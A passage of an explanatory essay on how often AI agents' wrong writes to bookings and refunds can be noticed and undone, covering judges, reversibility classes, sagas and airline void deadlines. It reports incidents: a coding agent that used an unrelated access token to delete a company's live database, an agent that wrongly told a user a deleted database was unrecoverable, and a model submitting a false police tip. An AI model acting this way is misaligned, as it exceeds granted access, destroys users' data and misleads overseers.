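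The evidence on how well such judges work comes mostly from other kinds of task. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If a judge of bookings had the same error rates and checked 1,000 bookings with p = 0.9, it would flag about 49 of the 100 wrong bookings and 62 of the 900 correct ones.

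More judges do not necessarily help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. When Iyengar took the majority of nine verdicts instead of one, acceptance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Extra verdicts increase the share of accepted answers that are correct only if they raise the acceptance rate of correct answers relative to that of wrong ones. They did so on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%.

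A booking may be easier to judge than a mathematics problem, since the judge only has to compare a date in the conversation with a date in the request. But if the customer was unclear or the policy is ambiguous, the judge may misread the case the same way the agent did.

### The agent's own confidence

An agent can also estimate how likely it is to have done the task correctly, and an employee can check the cases where its confidence is low. This works only if the agent reports lower confidence in wrong writes than in correct ones. If an agent reports 80% confidence in every booking and gets 80% right, its estimates are accurate on average but don't help the employee choose which bookings to check.

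Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compared every successful run with every failed one and counted how often the success had the higher confidence rating. If an agent chose ratings at random, this would happen about half the time. The figures on the dashboard are 41% for Claude 3 Haiku, 57% for GPT-5.2 and 72% for GPT-5.5. Confidence has become a useful signal on the airline tasks, but in more than a quarter of the pairs GPT-5.5 was at least as confident in the failure as in the success. On GAIA, the measure has not clearly improved, and some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones.

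The agents in the study rated their confidence only after finishing the task, when a live booking would already have changed. A company could ask for the rating before the agent makes the change, but the study does not show how accurate the rating would be then.

### Complaints and late discovery

The customer usually knows best whether a change is right, but often notices an error last, because not every passenger reads the confirmation email.

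The customer may also have the wrong information. Passengers normally see the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so if the agent enters Sunday and then writes that it has booked Saturday, the conversation gives them no reason to object. Conversely, the customer whom GPT-4o mini told about savings of $14,965 might have complained about five changes that were all correct.

Customers may not complain about errors that benefit them, such as a $300 refund that should have been $30. The company will find these errors only if it compares its refunds with what customers should have received. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in the Princeton study.

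Other writes affect people who never dealt with the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Nobody had asked the police for anything, so no customer would complain that the result was wrong. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

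The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. Still, the case shows how long a write can go unnoticed, even at a company that studies its models' behaviour closely. If an agent had moved a passenger to the wrong flight, a check that took two months would almost certainly have come after departure, so d would have been zero for that booking no matter how accurate the check was.

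### How many attempts an imperfect check can support

Even when failed attempts carry no penalty, an imperfect check limits how many are worth making. Stroebl and colleagues showed this in 2024 using the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues had evaluated Codex. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether it was really correct. When the penalty for accepting a faulty program was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison.

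The easy problems drop out first, so later attempts bring in a growing share of faulty programs. When there is nothing to undo, the earlier condition for a further attempt becomes

g > R / (1 + R)

where R is the cost of a faulty program divided by the benefit of a correct one, and g is the share of the programs accepted at the next attempt that will be correct. For R = 1, more than half of the newly accepted programs must be correct. For R = 4 it is 80%, and for R = 8 about 89%.

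In an invented example, a model faces 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones. On an easy problem, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct, and the tests catch every mistake. On a hard problem, the model never writes a correct program, but each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a faulty program that passes the tests.

| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Share correct (g) |
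|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 3 | 10 | 1.6 | 86% |
| 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 66% |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 51% |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 37% |

The best number of attempts is six for R = 1, three for R = 4 and two for R = 8. If g is too low even at the first attempt, the best number is zero. In the study, the decline was much slower for some models, such as Meta's Code Llama, which could benefit from many more attempts when faulty programs did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference.

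For the earlier booking, with a benefit of $30 and a loss of $100, R is about 3.3, so at least 77% of newly accepted bookings would have to be correct. This applies only to attempts that the airline can check before it changes the record.

In October 2026, Iyengar studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between making attempts and checking them. With a single attempt, a check cannot raise the success rate, because it can only reject, and some of what it rejects is correct. If the agent's success rate is p and the check rejects a fraction f of correct attempts, the success rate falls to p(1 − f). Iyengar measured this with an agent that fixes software faults. Having a model judge each fix lowered the agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the model rejected about 23% of the correct fixes.

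The result changes if the agent is allowed to retry. In an example with 1,000 booking requests and p = 0.9, a check rejects half of wrong bookings and 10% of correct ones, and the record does not change until the check accepts a booking.

| | Correct bookings | Wrong bookings | Requests not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Check, one attempt | 810 | 50 | 140 |
| Check, second attempt after a rejection | 923 | 57 | 20 |

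Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the model and the check are right, and then chooses a plan. For the software agent, it used no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter check with four or more. In every setting Iyengar tested, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

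For bookings, a wrong answer and no answer are not equally bad, although this comparison treats them that way. In the table, a check with one attempt results in 90 fewer correct bookings and 50 fewer wrong ones. If a correct booking is worth $30 and an uncompleted request is worth nothing, the check pays for itself once a wrong booking costs more than $54. An airline might therefore want a check even if it lowers the success rate.

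SPLIT also requires tasks with known answers. An airline would need staff to produce them by reviewing past conversations, and those staff would face the same ambiguities as the people who wrote the benchmark.

### Will better models solve the problem?

There is good evidence that models are improving, and if this continues, wrong writes may become so rare that the loss of retries hardly matters. The leading models now complete about 80% of airline tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in 2024, although corrections to the tasks explain some of the increase. In the Princeton study, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in almost two thirds of its runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in about one in sixteen.

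Rabanser and colleagues reply that a perfect model would be perfectly reliable, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until they are, two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, and a company can plan around predictable failures. The reply is convincing for today's agents, but it does not show that the number of errors will stay high. Errors fall whenever the success rate p rises. An airline with a million requests a year would have 200,000 failures at a success rate of 80% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

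But the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Iyengar compared 17 models on the programming problems and found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often. The share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This means that d, as used for bookings, fell from 98.5% to 69%.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that programs that pass the tests are more likely to be faulty if they come from a weak model. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and that every correct program passes. In 1,000 attempts, the weak model produces 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12% of its accepted programs are faulty. The strong model produces 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones that pass, so 3% are faulty. The strong model's accepted programs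 are more reliable, even though the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

A company can sometimes correct for this. Iyengar found a similar pattern with 19 models that score answers instead of passing or failing them. With 16 of the 19, wrong answers from the stronger of two models passed a fixed threshold more often, but the pattern disappeared after Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each model. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust. In either case, a company that switches to a better agent has to measure the error rates of its checks again, because the old rates may no longer apply.

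Companies may also give better agents harder work. An airline that trusts its agent with seat changes may next let it handle refunds after cancelled connections, and GPT-5.5's results on the banking tasks show how far the success rate can drop when the rules are harder to find. If the company's policy allows several possible refunds, someone at the company has to decide what the policy means, because a better model can't determine which refund is correct.

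## What undoing a write can restore

Once someone notices a wrong write, the agent can usefully retry only if somebody can undo it. Undoing can mean either restoration or compensation. Restoration returns the record and its consequences to their state before the write. Compensation is a second write that offsets the first but leaves some difference, such as a fee.

In the earlier example, an agent moved a passenger from a $310 Friday seat to Sunday instead of Saturday. If the airline notices within a minute, it can probably put the passenger back in the same Friday seat at the same fare, and the agent can try again from the original booking. If another customer has already taken the seat, the airline can still offer a different seat or a voucher. The agent can try again in that case too, but the passenger has lost the Friday seat.

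### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

- The earlier state exists in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the write.
- The actor, meaning the agent or the person it works for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A system can meet one requirement for undoing a write and fail the others. An airline's log may show that a passenger held seat 14C on Friday, but the agent has no right to take the seat from the passenger who has it now. If an agent emails an itinerary to the wrong address, the company can delete its own copy, but the recipient may already have read the email.

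The third requirement is hard to meet for a system of record, because other people use the record to make decisions. Exact restoration is therefore most realistic for internal fields that outsiders never see, or in the short time before anyone reacts.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort tool calls into five classes. The examples below are invented.

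| Class | What the actor can do afterwards | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Looking up a fare | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Put back the saved state, which no outsider has seen | Changing an internal label on a booking after saving the old one | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a hotel room with a $20 cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
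| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing an employee's access to the payroll system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Neither restore nor compensate | Emailing one customer's itinerary to another | Never act alone |

The class of a write determines how much of the benefit of retries remains. For an R1 write, the chance r of undoing it is close to 1 and the cost c is close to zero, so almost all of the benefit remains if someone notices the error. For R2, r is also high, but each retry incurs a fee that may exceed the value of another attempt. For R3, r depends on whether someone else helps and how soon. For R4, r is zero, so only the first attempt counts.

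A call takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. A message that an agent deliberately sends to outsiders is R4 even if the agent can delete the stored copy. But if a rebooking tool automatically sends a confirmation email, the class depends only on whether the actor can reverse the rebooking. This choice is debatable because a passenger who reads the wrong confirmation may book a hotel for the wrong night.

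The registry of 536 tools contains 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are irreversible (R4) and 15% are exactly restorable (R1). The share of agents' writes that are irreversible may be lower, because the registry grades each tool by its broadest effect and agents may use the milder tools far more often.

The grades are also the AI-assisted drafts mentioned earlier. Their review was not independent, because Sufi approved most of its ratings in batches after an AI proposed them. Of the 73 ratings that differed from the drafts, 67 were stricter and six were milder.

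Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The review agreed with the draft grade for 58 of the 68 tools graded R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as exactly restorable, the review confirmed one and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. People can apparently tell a lookup from an irreversible act fairly well, but whether a change can be undone depends on assumptions about who saw it and who has the authority to reverse it.

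The hints that come with tools in the Model Context Protocol are even less informative about this middle range, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2. A tool's author can mark it as destructive or not, but cannot state that the user can cancel for $20. Every R2 tool in the comparison therefore received a different class, which accounts for 13 of the 118 differences mentioned earlier. If a company required approval from R2 upwards, using the hints instead of the registry would change the decision for 61 tools, removing the approval requirement for 20 and adding it for 41.

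### When an undo erases someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file, using a copy saved before the edit. In some tests, another person changed the file after the agent did. The first method restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's change.

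| Later edit by someone else | Whole file | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file. If the software does not change the file, the agent's mistake remains until a person corrects it.

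Databases behaved similarly. In one test, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo then deleted the table along with the new row. The database now matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared the two states would have reported a perfect restoration.

In Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project's files, the documented undo steps back by one version. When another contributor had saved a newer version after the agent's, the undo removed the contributor's version from the tip of the project's history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk.

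Databases have a built-in undo, called a rollback, but it works only until the program commits its changes, which makes them permanent. The tool in the tests committed each change before it replied to the agent, so by the time the agent could have seen a mistake, it was too late to roll back.

A conditional undo worked better. The software saved the old value and restored it only where the record still held the agent's value. For the Sunday booking, this would mean "set the day to Friday if it is still Sunday". If the passenger has since moved to Monday, the undo does nothing and leaves the Monday booking in place. In the tests, the conditional undo also left later changes to other rows intact.

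These tests used a few invented files and databases, and nobody else was writing during the undo itself. A busy reservation system has many simultaneous writers, so the tests show how a snapshot can cause damage but not how often it would.

### Sagas

Database researchers studied the same problem in the 1980s. A transaction is a group of changes that a database carries out completely or not at all. The database usually locks the records involved while a transaction runs, which can hold up other customers' transactions if it takes hours or waits for a customer to reply. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of shorter ones, called a saga, so that other customers' transactions can run between the steps.

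Each step T in a saga has a compensating step C that offsets it. If a saga has steps T1 to T5 and the system has to stop after T3, it runs C3, C2 and C1. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel, and the car rental fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. Reverse order makes sense because later steps may depend on earlier ones, as a seat choice depends on a booking.

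The paper's airline example also shows why a compensating step should not restore the old value. Suppose a flight has 120 reservations, the saga adds one, and two other customers then book, making 123. To cancel its own reservation, the saga must subtract one, leaving 122. Restoring the saved figure of 120 would drop the other two customers from the count.

A saga depends on its compensating steps, which can fail. For example, a hotel's free-cancellation period may have ended, or its booking system may be down. If each compensation works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a system can undo two writes about 90% of the time and ten writes about 60% of the time. In the earlier model, with p = 0.9 for the whole task and half of errors noticed, the share of initially wrong tasks that are eventually corrected is about 43% with two writes and 28% with ten. A task with more writes therefore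 loses more of the benefit of retries, even if each write can usually be undone.

Compensation also does nothing for people who have already relied on the change. Garcia-Molina and Salem say the system makes no effort to notify or stop other transactions that read the results of a step before it was compensated. If a saga takes the last seat on a flight and releases it ten minutes later, the seat count is correct again, but a customer who saw a full flight in that time may have booked with another airline.

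Sagas were designed for tasks that stop partway, but an agent's wrong booking usually doesn't stop the task. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, describe such a transaction as committed "erroneously", meaning that the system found nothing wrong with it but someone later discovers an outside reason why it was a mistake. Compensation can also help in this case, but a person or a check has to trigger it.

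### Agents that plan for undoing

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Most of the work concerned storing and retrieving that information, and the survey describes rollback as "the rarest capability". Three recent designs do address rollback, one before a write, one while several agents are working, and one after the customer changes the request.

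#### POLAR

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo a write before allowing it. A person first specifies, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a write, the software searches these entries for a sequence of calls that would undo it and checks the conditions against the current records.

The software then scores each undo step between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores up to 1, depending on how confident the author of the entry was. A compensation scores less, in proportion to what it loses. Using something up irreversibly or causing an external side effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the write if that score is below 0.80. For example, if the author is fully confident in an entry and gives cancelling a booking a loss of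 0.1, the score is 0.9 and the software allows the booking. With a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.7 and the software blocks it.

On τ²-bench, this raised the average score on airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models. The two models that had done best without it lost 0.07 and 0.12. In retail, five of the six models did worse, and across all three domains only eight of 18 model-domain combinations improved.

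The airline gains do not show that the search itself is useful. In some tasks, the agent is correct only if it refuses, so software that blocks many writes will improve the score of a weak agent that makes too many. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not separate the effect of the search from that of cautious blocking. The losses are easier to explain, because software that blocks every write it can't reverse also blocks legitimate changes that customers want.

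#### CoAgent

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with several agents that change the same live system at once. The software fixes an order for the agents at the start, and the result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. If a later agent writes too early, the software may have to undo that write, let the earlier agent write, and then reapply the later agent's write.

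Every write tool in the system therefore has three parts. The prepare step saves whatever an undo would need, the execute step makes the change, and the reverse step undoes it. For example, before the execute step deletes a database, the prepare step copies its structure and rows, because the deletion destroys the information that the undo needs. In ten tests where agents competed over the same data, the system came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time and finished 1.4 times as fast.

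Payments and external emails have no reverse step. The software holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished, because those agents could change the facts behind them. This prevents conflicts between agents, but it does not check whether the payment is right. An agent working alone has no earlier agent to wait for, so a wrong refund would go out at once. The software also deletes the saved data when an agent's session commits, which is too soon to undo an error that a customer reports the next day.

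#### Revisable execution

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) ask in *Revisable by Design* what an agent should do if the customer changes the request halfway through. They divide actions into four classes: reads, which they call idempotent, and reversible, compensable and irreversible writes. If a compensable action conflicts with the new request, someone must pay for the compensation. If an irreversible action conflicts with it, the agent can't fully satisfy the request. Better planning by the model can't change this, but better tools can, for example if an airline adds a way to cancel.

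The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so its practical value depends on classifying actions correctly. The theory also measures a task's flexibility by the share of its tools that are read-only or reversible. This can be misleading, because an agent with nine harmless tools and one payment tool may use the payment tool in every task.

When the request changes, the agent finds its earliest compensable or irreversible action that no longer fits, undoes everything from that point on, and plans again. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks with the DeepSeek-V3 model, this rule produced results about as good as starting over while discarding about one fifteenth as many completed steps. Zhai and colleagues prove that the rule is the cheapest under certain assumptions, but they compare it only with other rules that undo everything from a single point on. If an agent has booked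 a flight and then a concert ticket, and only the flight is now on the wrong day, the rule cancels both, even though cancelling only the flight could save a fee.

#### Messages and payments

The three designs treat a message and a payment as follows.

| Design | Message to an outsider | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR | Blocked if listed as an outside side effect | Blocked if listed as irreversible or as an outside side effect |
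| CoAgent | Held until earlier agents finish, then sent | Held until earlier agents finish, then made |
| Revisable execution | Compensable with a correction | Irreversible once settled |

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible. Both can be right, depending on the email. If an agent sends a passenger the wrong departure time a week before the flight, a correction an hour later repairs nearly all the damage. If it sends a passenger's medical details to a stranger, a correction does not help. A company that puts all emails in one class will be too strict with the first kind or too lax with the second.

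### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's live database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted the next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was working in a test environment when it found mismatched login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, not knowing that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live data, and Railway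 had stored its backups on the same volume.

The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, so Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

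PocketOS most likely got all its data back about three days after the deletion, though reports disagree. Techzine writes that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, which matches Crane's first post, but it was probably describing the situation before the recovery. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery.

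Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up backups themselves. The deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. The means of recovery existed, but neither the agent nor Crane could see or use them. The agent could not undo the deletion and Crane would find it hard to recover the data, but Railway's staff could apparently restore it.

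Even a full recovery of the data only compensated for the deletion, because the rental companies had already spent a Saturday without their bookings. They had probably also entered new bookings in the three-month-old copy, and simply restoring the deleted database would have erased those, as in the file tests.

Not every Railway customer had the same outcome. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong volume through the same call and asked for any surviving copy. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the discussion ended without a recovery. By Abdelwahab's account, Railway should have had an offsite copy of that volume too. So the chance r of undoing this write seems to have depended partly on how far Railway's staff pursued the case.

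Railway has since changed the call to delay deletion by 48 hours, as its website already did. Customers can now undo a deletion without help, but only if they notice it in that time.

The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, later asked Railway for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, but here a database command had deleted the tables and left the volume intact. According to the accepted reply on Railway's forum, the company could not reverse individual commands unless the customer had made backups. The customer turned to the database's own log of changes to reconstruct the data.

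An agent can be wrong about what its user can recover. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but it was later recovered from saved checkpoints. Replit then had the agent check the platform's documentation before answering questions about recovery.

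Companies can also buy software that takes snapshots of their systems and reverses an agent's changes. Rubrik, a security company, has sold such a tool since August 2025. Its head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

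## Where a flight rebooking and a refund become final

An agent that rebooks a flight starts with calls it can abandon without consequence, then makes one that changes the booking. A refund follows the same pattern. The time available to undo either one depends on the rules of airlines, payment companies and bank networks.

### From the search to a quote

The passenger in the earlier example has a Friday seat that cost $310 and wants to switch to a Saturday flight that costs $340. The agent looks up the booking and searches for flights. Both calls only read data, so the agent can safely repeat them or stop, unless the search also holds a seat. Suppose the agent has already confused Saturday with Sunday, and Sunday seats also cost $340.

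Next, the agent needs a price for the change. Duffel runs a programming interface through which travel businesses sell flights from many airlines. Duffel's *Changing an Order*, a guide for developers, divides a change into four steps:

1. The software requests a change, naming the flight to remove and the route, date and cabin of the flight to add.
2. Duffel returns offers, each with the price of the change, the airline's penalty and an expiry time.
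3. The software selects an offer, which creates a pending change.
4. The software confirms the pending change and pays for it.

In the guide's example, a family moves its return flight by six days. The family pays £50, the airline's penalty is £25, and the offers expire after three days. The booking doesn't change until the fourth step. Before then, an agent could request quotes for both Saturday and Sunday, check them against the conversation and drop the wrong one, so retries help almost as much as they do with a draft letter.

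The price of a pending change can still move, so Duffel advises developers to let the customer review the final price before confirming. Another customer may also buy the last seat unless the airline holds it. The customer could catch the Sunday error during the review, but only if it shows the date as well as the price. A message that reads "Your change costs $30" would look right, because both days cost the same.

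An agent may also be unable to undo a change through the interface it used to make it. Duffel's *Order Change Offers* warns that even when a fare allows a modification, the developer may have to ask Duffel's staff or the airline to make it. The airline keeps the system of record, and Duffel describes its own copy of an order as a view of the airline's. Duffel considers its copy up to date if it synchronised with the airline's within the last minute. An agent that checks its work against an older copy may miss a change.

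### What the confirmation sets in motion

Once the agent confirms the change to Sunday, the airline releases the Friday seat, issues a new ticket, charges $30 and emails a confirmation. These effects become final at different times.

The Friday seat may be the first thing that can't be recovered. On a busy flight, another customer could buy it within minutes, while on a half-empty one the airline could probably give it back days later. The airline can return the $30 but may lose a little in fees. For example, *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide from the large payment company Stripe, explains that Stripe keeps its processing fee from the original payment. Nobody can recall the email, but a prompt correction is usually enough. The new ticket has a fixed deadline.

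### Voiding the ticket

Travel agencies can void a recent ticket, which means cancelling it before the sale becomes final in the airline's accounts. An AI agent that works for an agency has to meet the agency deadlines below, though an airline may give its own support agent more freedom.

US agencies report their ticket sales to airlines through a company called ARC. Delta's *Refund, Exchange and Void Guidelines* sets these deadlines for them:

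| What the agency did on Friday | Last chance to void it |
|---|---|
| Sold a new ticket | Monday, 11:59 p.m. |
| Exchanged a ticket for another flight | Friday, 11:59 p.m. |
| Refunded a ticket | Friday, 11:59 p.m. |

A rebooking is an exchange, so it has the shorter deadline. American Airlines' *ARC/IAR* likewise requires agencies to void an exchange on the day they make it. Both airlines are stricter than ARC, which accepts voids of exchanges until the end of the next business day, according to its *Expedited Reporting Agency FAQs*. Travelport's *Voiding Tickets (ARC)*, a manual for a reservation system that agencies use, notes that some airlines do not let agencies void exchanges at all.

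With a midnight deadline, a change the agent makes at 9 a.m. leaves 15 hours to catch an error, while a change at 11 p.m. leaves one. If agents make exchanges evenly through the day and every passenger takes 12 hours to notice an error, half of the errors are found after the deadline.

The deadline exists because other companies start acting on the transaction once it passes. According to ARC's *Veterans Day Holiday Schedule*, ARC locks exchanges after one business day and sends them to the airlines, while billing and refund data goes to card processors. After that, fixing a mistake requires a new transaction at current prices.

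Voiding a ticket also changes the record, and an agent can get it wrong. Travelport notes that nobody can "unvoid" an electronic ticket, so an agent that voids the wrong one has to issue another. American advises agencies to check that they have both voided the ticket and cancelled the itinerary, which are separate. It also warns that the passenger may still have to pay if the agency voids the ticket in its reservation system but not in its sales report, or the other way round.

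Agencies in most other countries have less time. Travelport's *Void tickets* says they can void new tickets and exchanges until the end of the day. Delta's *One (1) Day After Ticketing Refund Window for BSP Agencies Worldwide* lets them refund a new ticket without penalty until midnight the following day, but excludes exchanges.

### The US 24-hour rule

Under the US federal regulation in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, for at least 24 hours after a customer makes a reservation, an airline must either hold it at the quoted fare without payment or let the customer cancel without penalty. The rule applies only to reservations made a week or more before departure.

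The rule is unlikely to help the passenger in the example, who bought the Friday seat some time ago. Under the regulation, the 24 hours start when the customer makes the reservation, and later changes are not mentioned. Cathay Pacific's *U.S. Department of Transportation "U.S. DOT" 24 Hour Reservation Rule Requirement* tells agencies to count from the original booking. On that reading, a wrong change to an old booking does not start a new 24-hour period.

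Even a passenger who booked yesterday has a right to cancel but isn't guaranteed yesterday's price for a flight on another day. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013), an airline asked to change such a booking should either waive its change fee or offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. It may charge any difference in fare when it rebooks the customer. If the Saturday fare has risen from $340 to $460, moving a mistaken Sunday booking to Saturday would involve no penalty but still cost another $120.

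The guidance also lets an airline refuse to cancel half of a round trip when the fare depends on buying both halves. The passenger would then have to cancel the whole trip and buy the return flight again too. Cathay Pacific's policy does not guarantee that extras such as seat reservations will be restored.

### Why the order of writes matters

Some fares do not allow changes. In an example τ-bench conversation from Yao and colleagues, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The agent should refuse and suggest cancelling the booking and making a new one. Cancelling and rebooking takes two writes, and the agent has to decide which to make first.

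If the agent cancels the Friday seat first, the passenger has no seat until the Saturday booking succeeds. Meanwhile, the price may rise, the last Saturday seat may sell, or the bank may decline the card. If the agent books Saturday first and the booking fails, the passenger still has the Friday seat. The worst likely result of this order is that the passenger briefly holds two tickets.

If the second write fails 2% of the time, cancelling first leaves 20 out of 1,000 passengers without a seat, while booking first leaves 20 with an extra seat. An extra seat is much easier to deal with. A US agency that sold the new ticket on a Friday can void it until Monday night, and if the flight is at least a week away, the 24-hour rule should apply to the new booking.

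Booking the new ticket before cancelling the old one also gives more protection against a wrong date than an exchange does. An agent could send the passenger the new ticket's details and cancel the Friday seat only after the passenger has confirmed them. If the new ticket turned out to be for Sunday, the agency could void it and the passenger would still have the Friday seat.

But the passenger then has to pay $340 before getting anything back for the old ticket, and may get no money back. Delta's non-refundable tickets have no refund value. An agency can put the value of one towards a new ticket for a fee, and anything left over becomes a credit that only the same traveller can use, and only with Delta. Passengers with these tickets usually need an exchange, despite its shorter deadline.

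Duffel's confirmation step covers both the flight to remove and the flight to add in a single call, so the agent can't make the two changes in the wrong order. It doesn't prevent a wrong date, because the agent sends the mistaken Sunday date in that same call.

### The cost of noticing late

The table follows the Sunday booking as the Saturday flight fills up. The prices are invented, and the airline applies Delta's deadline for exchanges.

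| When someone notices | Saturday seat | What the airline can do | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before confirmation | $340 | Drop the pending change | Nothing |
| Ten minutes after | $340 | Void the exchange and start again | Little, if the Friday seat is still free |
| The next morning | $460 | Exchange Sunday for Saturday | $120, plus any change fee |
| Two days later | Full | Offer another day or a refund | The Saturday trip |

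In the earlier cost example, a correct booking was worth $30 to the airline and an uncorrected wrong one cost it $100, so correcting the error is worth $130. If the airline honours the original $340 fare the next morning, it gives up as much as $120 that another customer might have paid, leaving as little as $10 before staff time. A retry worth $130 ten minutes after the mistake can therefore lose over 90% of its value overnight, even though the airline can still carry it out. Once Saturday is full, the agent can't make the correct booking at any price the passenger would normally see.

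US refund law probably does not cover this loss. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2024) requires automatic refunds when an airline cancels or significantly changes a scheduled flight and the passenger rejects the alternatives offered or is offered none. In the example, all three flights leave as planned and only the passenger's booking is wrong.

If a travel agency's AI agent makes a mistake, the agency may have to pay for it. Cathay Pacific reserves the right to bill agencies for losses from improperly issued fares, and Delta may bill an agency that miscalculates the refund on a partly used ticket.

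### A refund, step by step

Suppose the airline decides to return the $30 the passenger paid for the unwanted change. The agent checks whether the passenger is eligible, works out the amount, finds the payment and submits the refund. The money then moves between banks, and the passenger receives a notice.

An eligibility check only reads data, so an agent can repeat it if unsure, but repeating it will not help if the agent's rules are outdated. For example, Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that until July 2027 the Department of Transportation will not enforce the refund requirement when an airline changes a flight's number, as long as the airline rebooks the passenger and the renumbered flight runs without significant change or delay. The department also plans to narrow what counts as a cancellation. A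 separate rule on how airlines classify delays will take effect in February 2027, but according to CBS News' *Airline delay rule that could affect hotel, meal vouchers pushed back*, it does not change passengers' refund rights. An agent that confuses these rules could make the same mistake with every customer in the same position.

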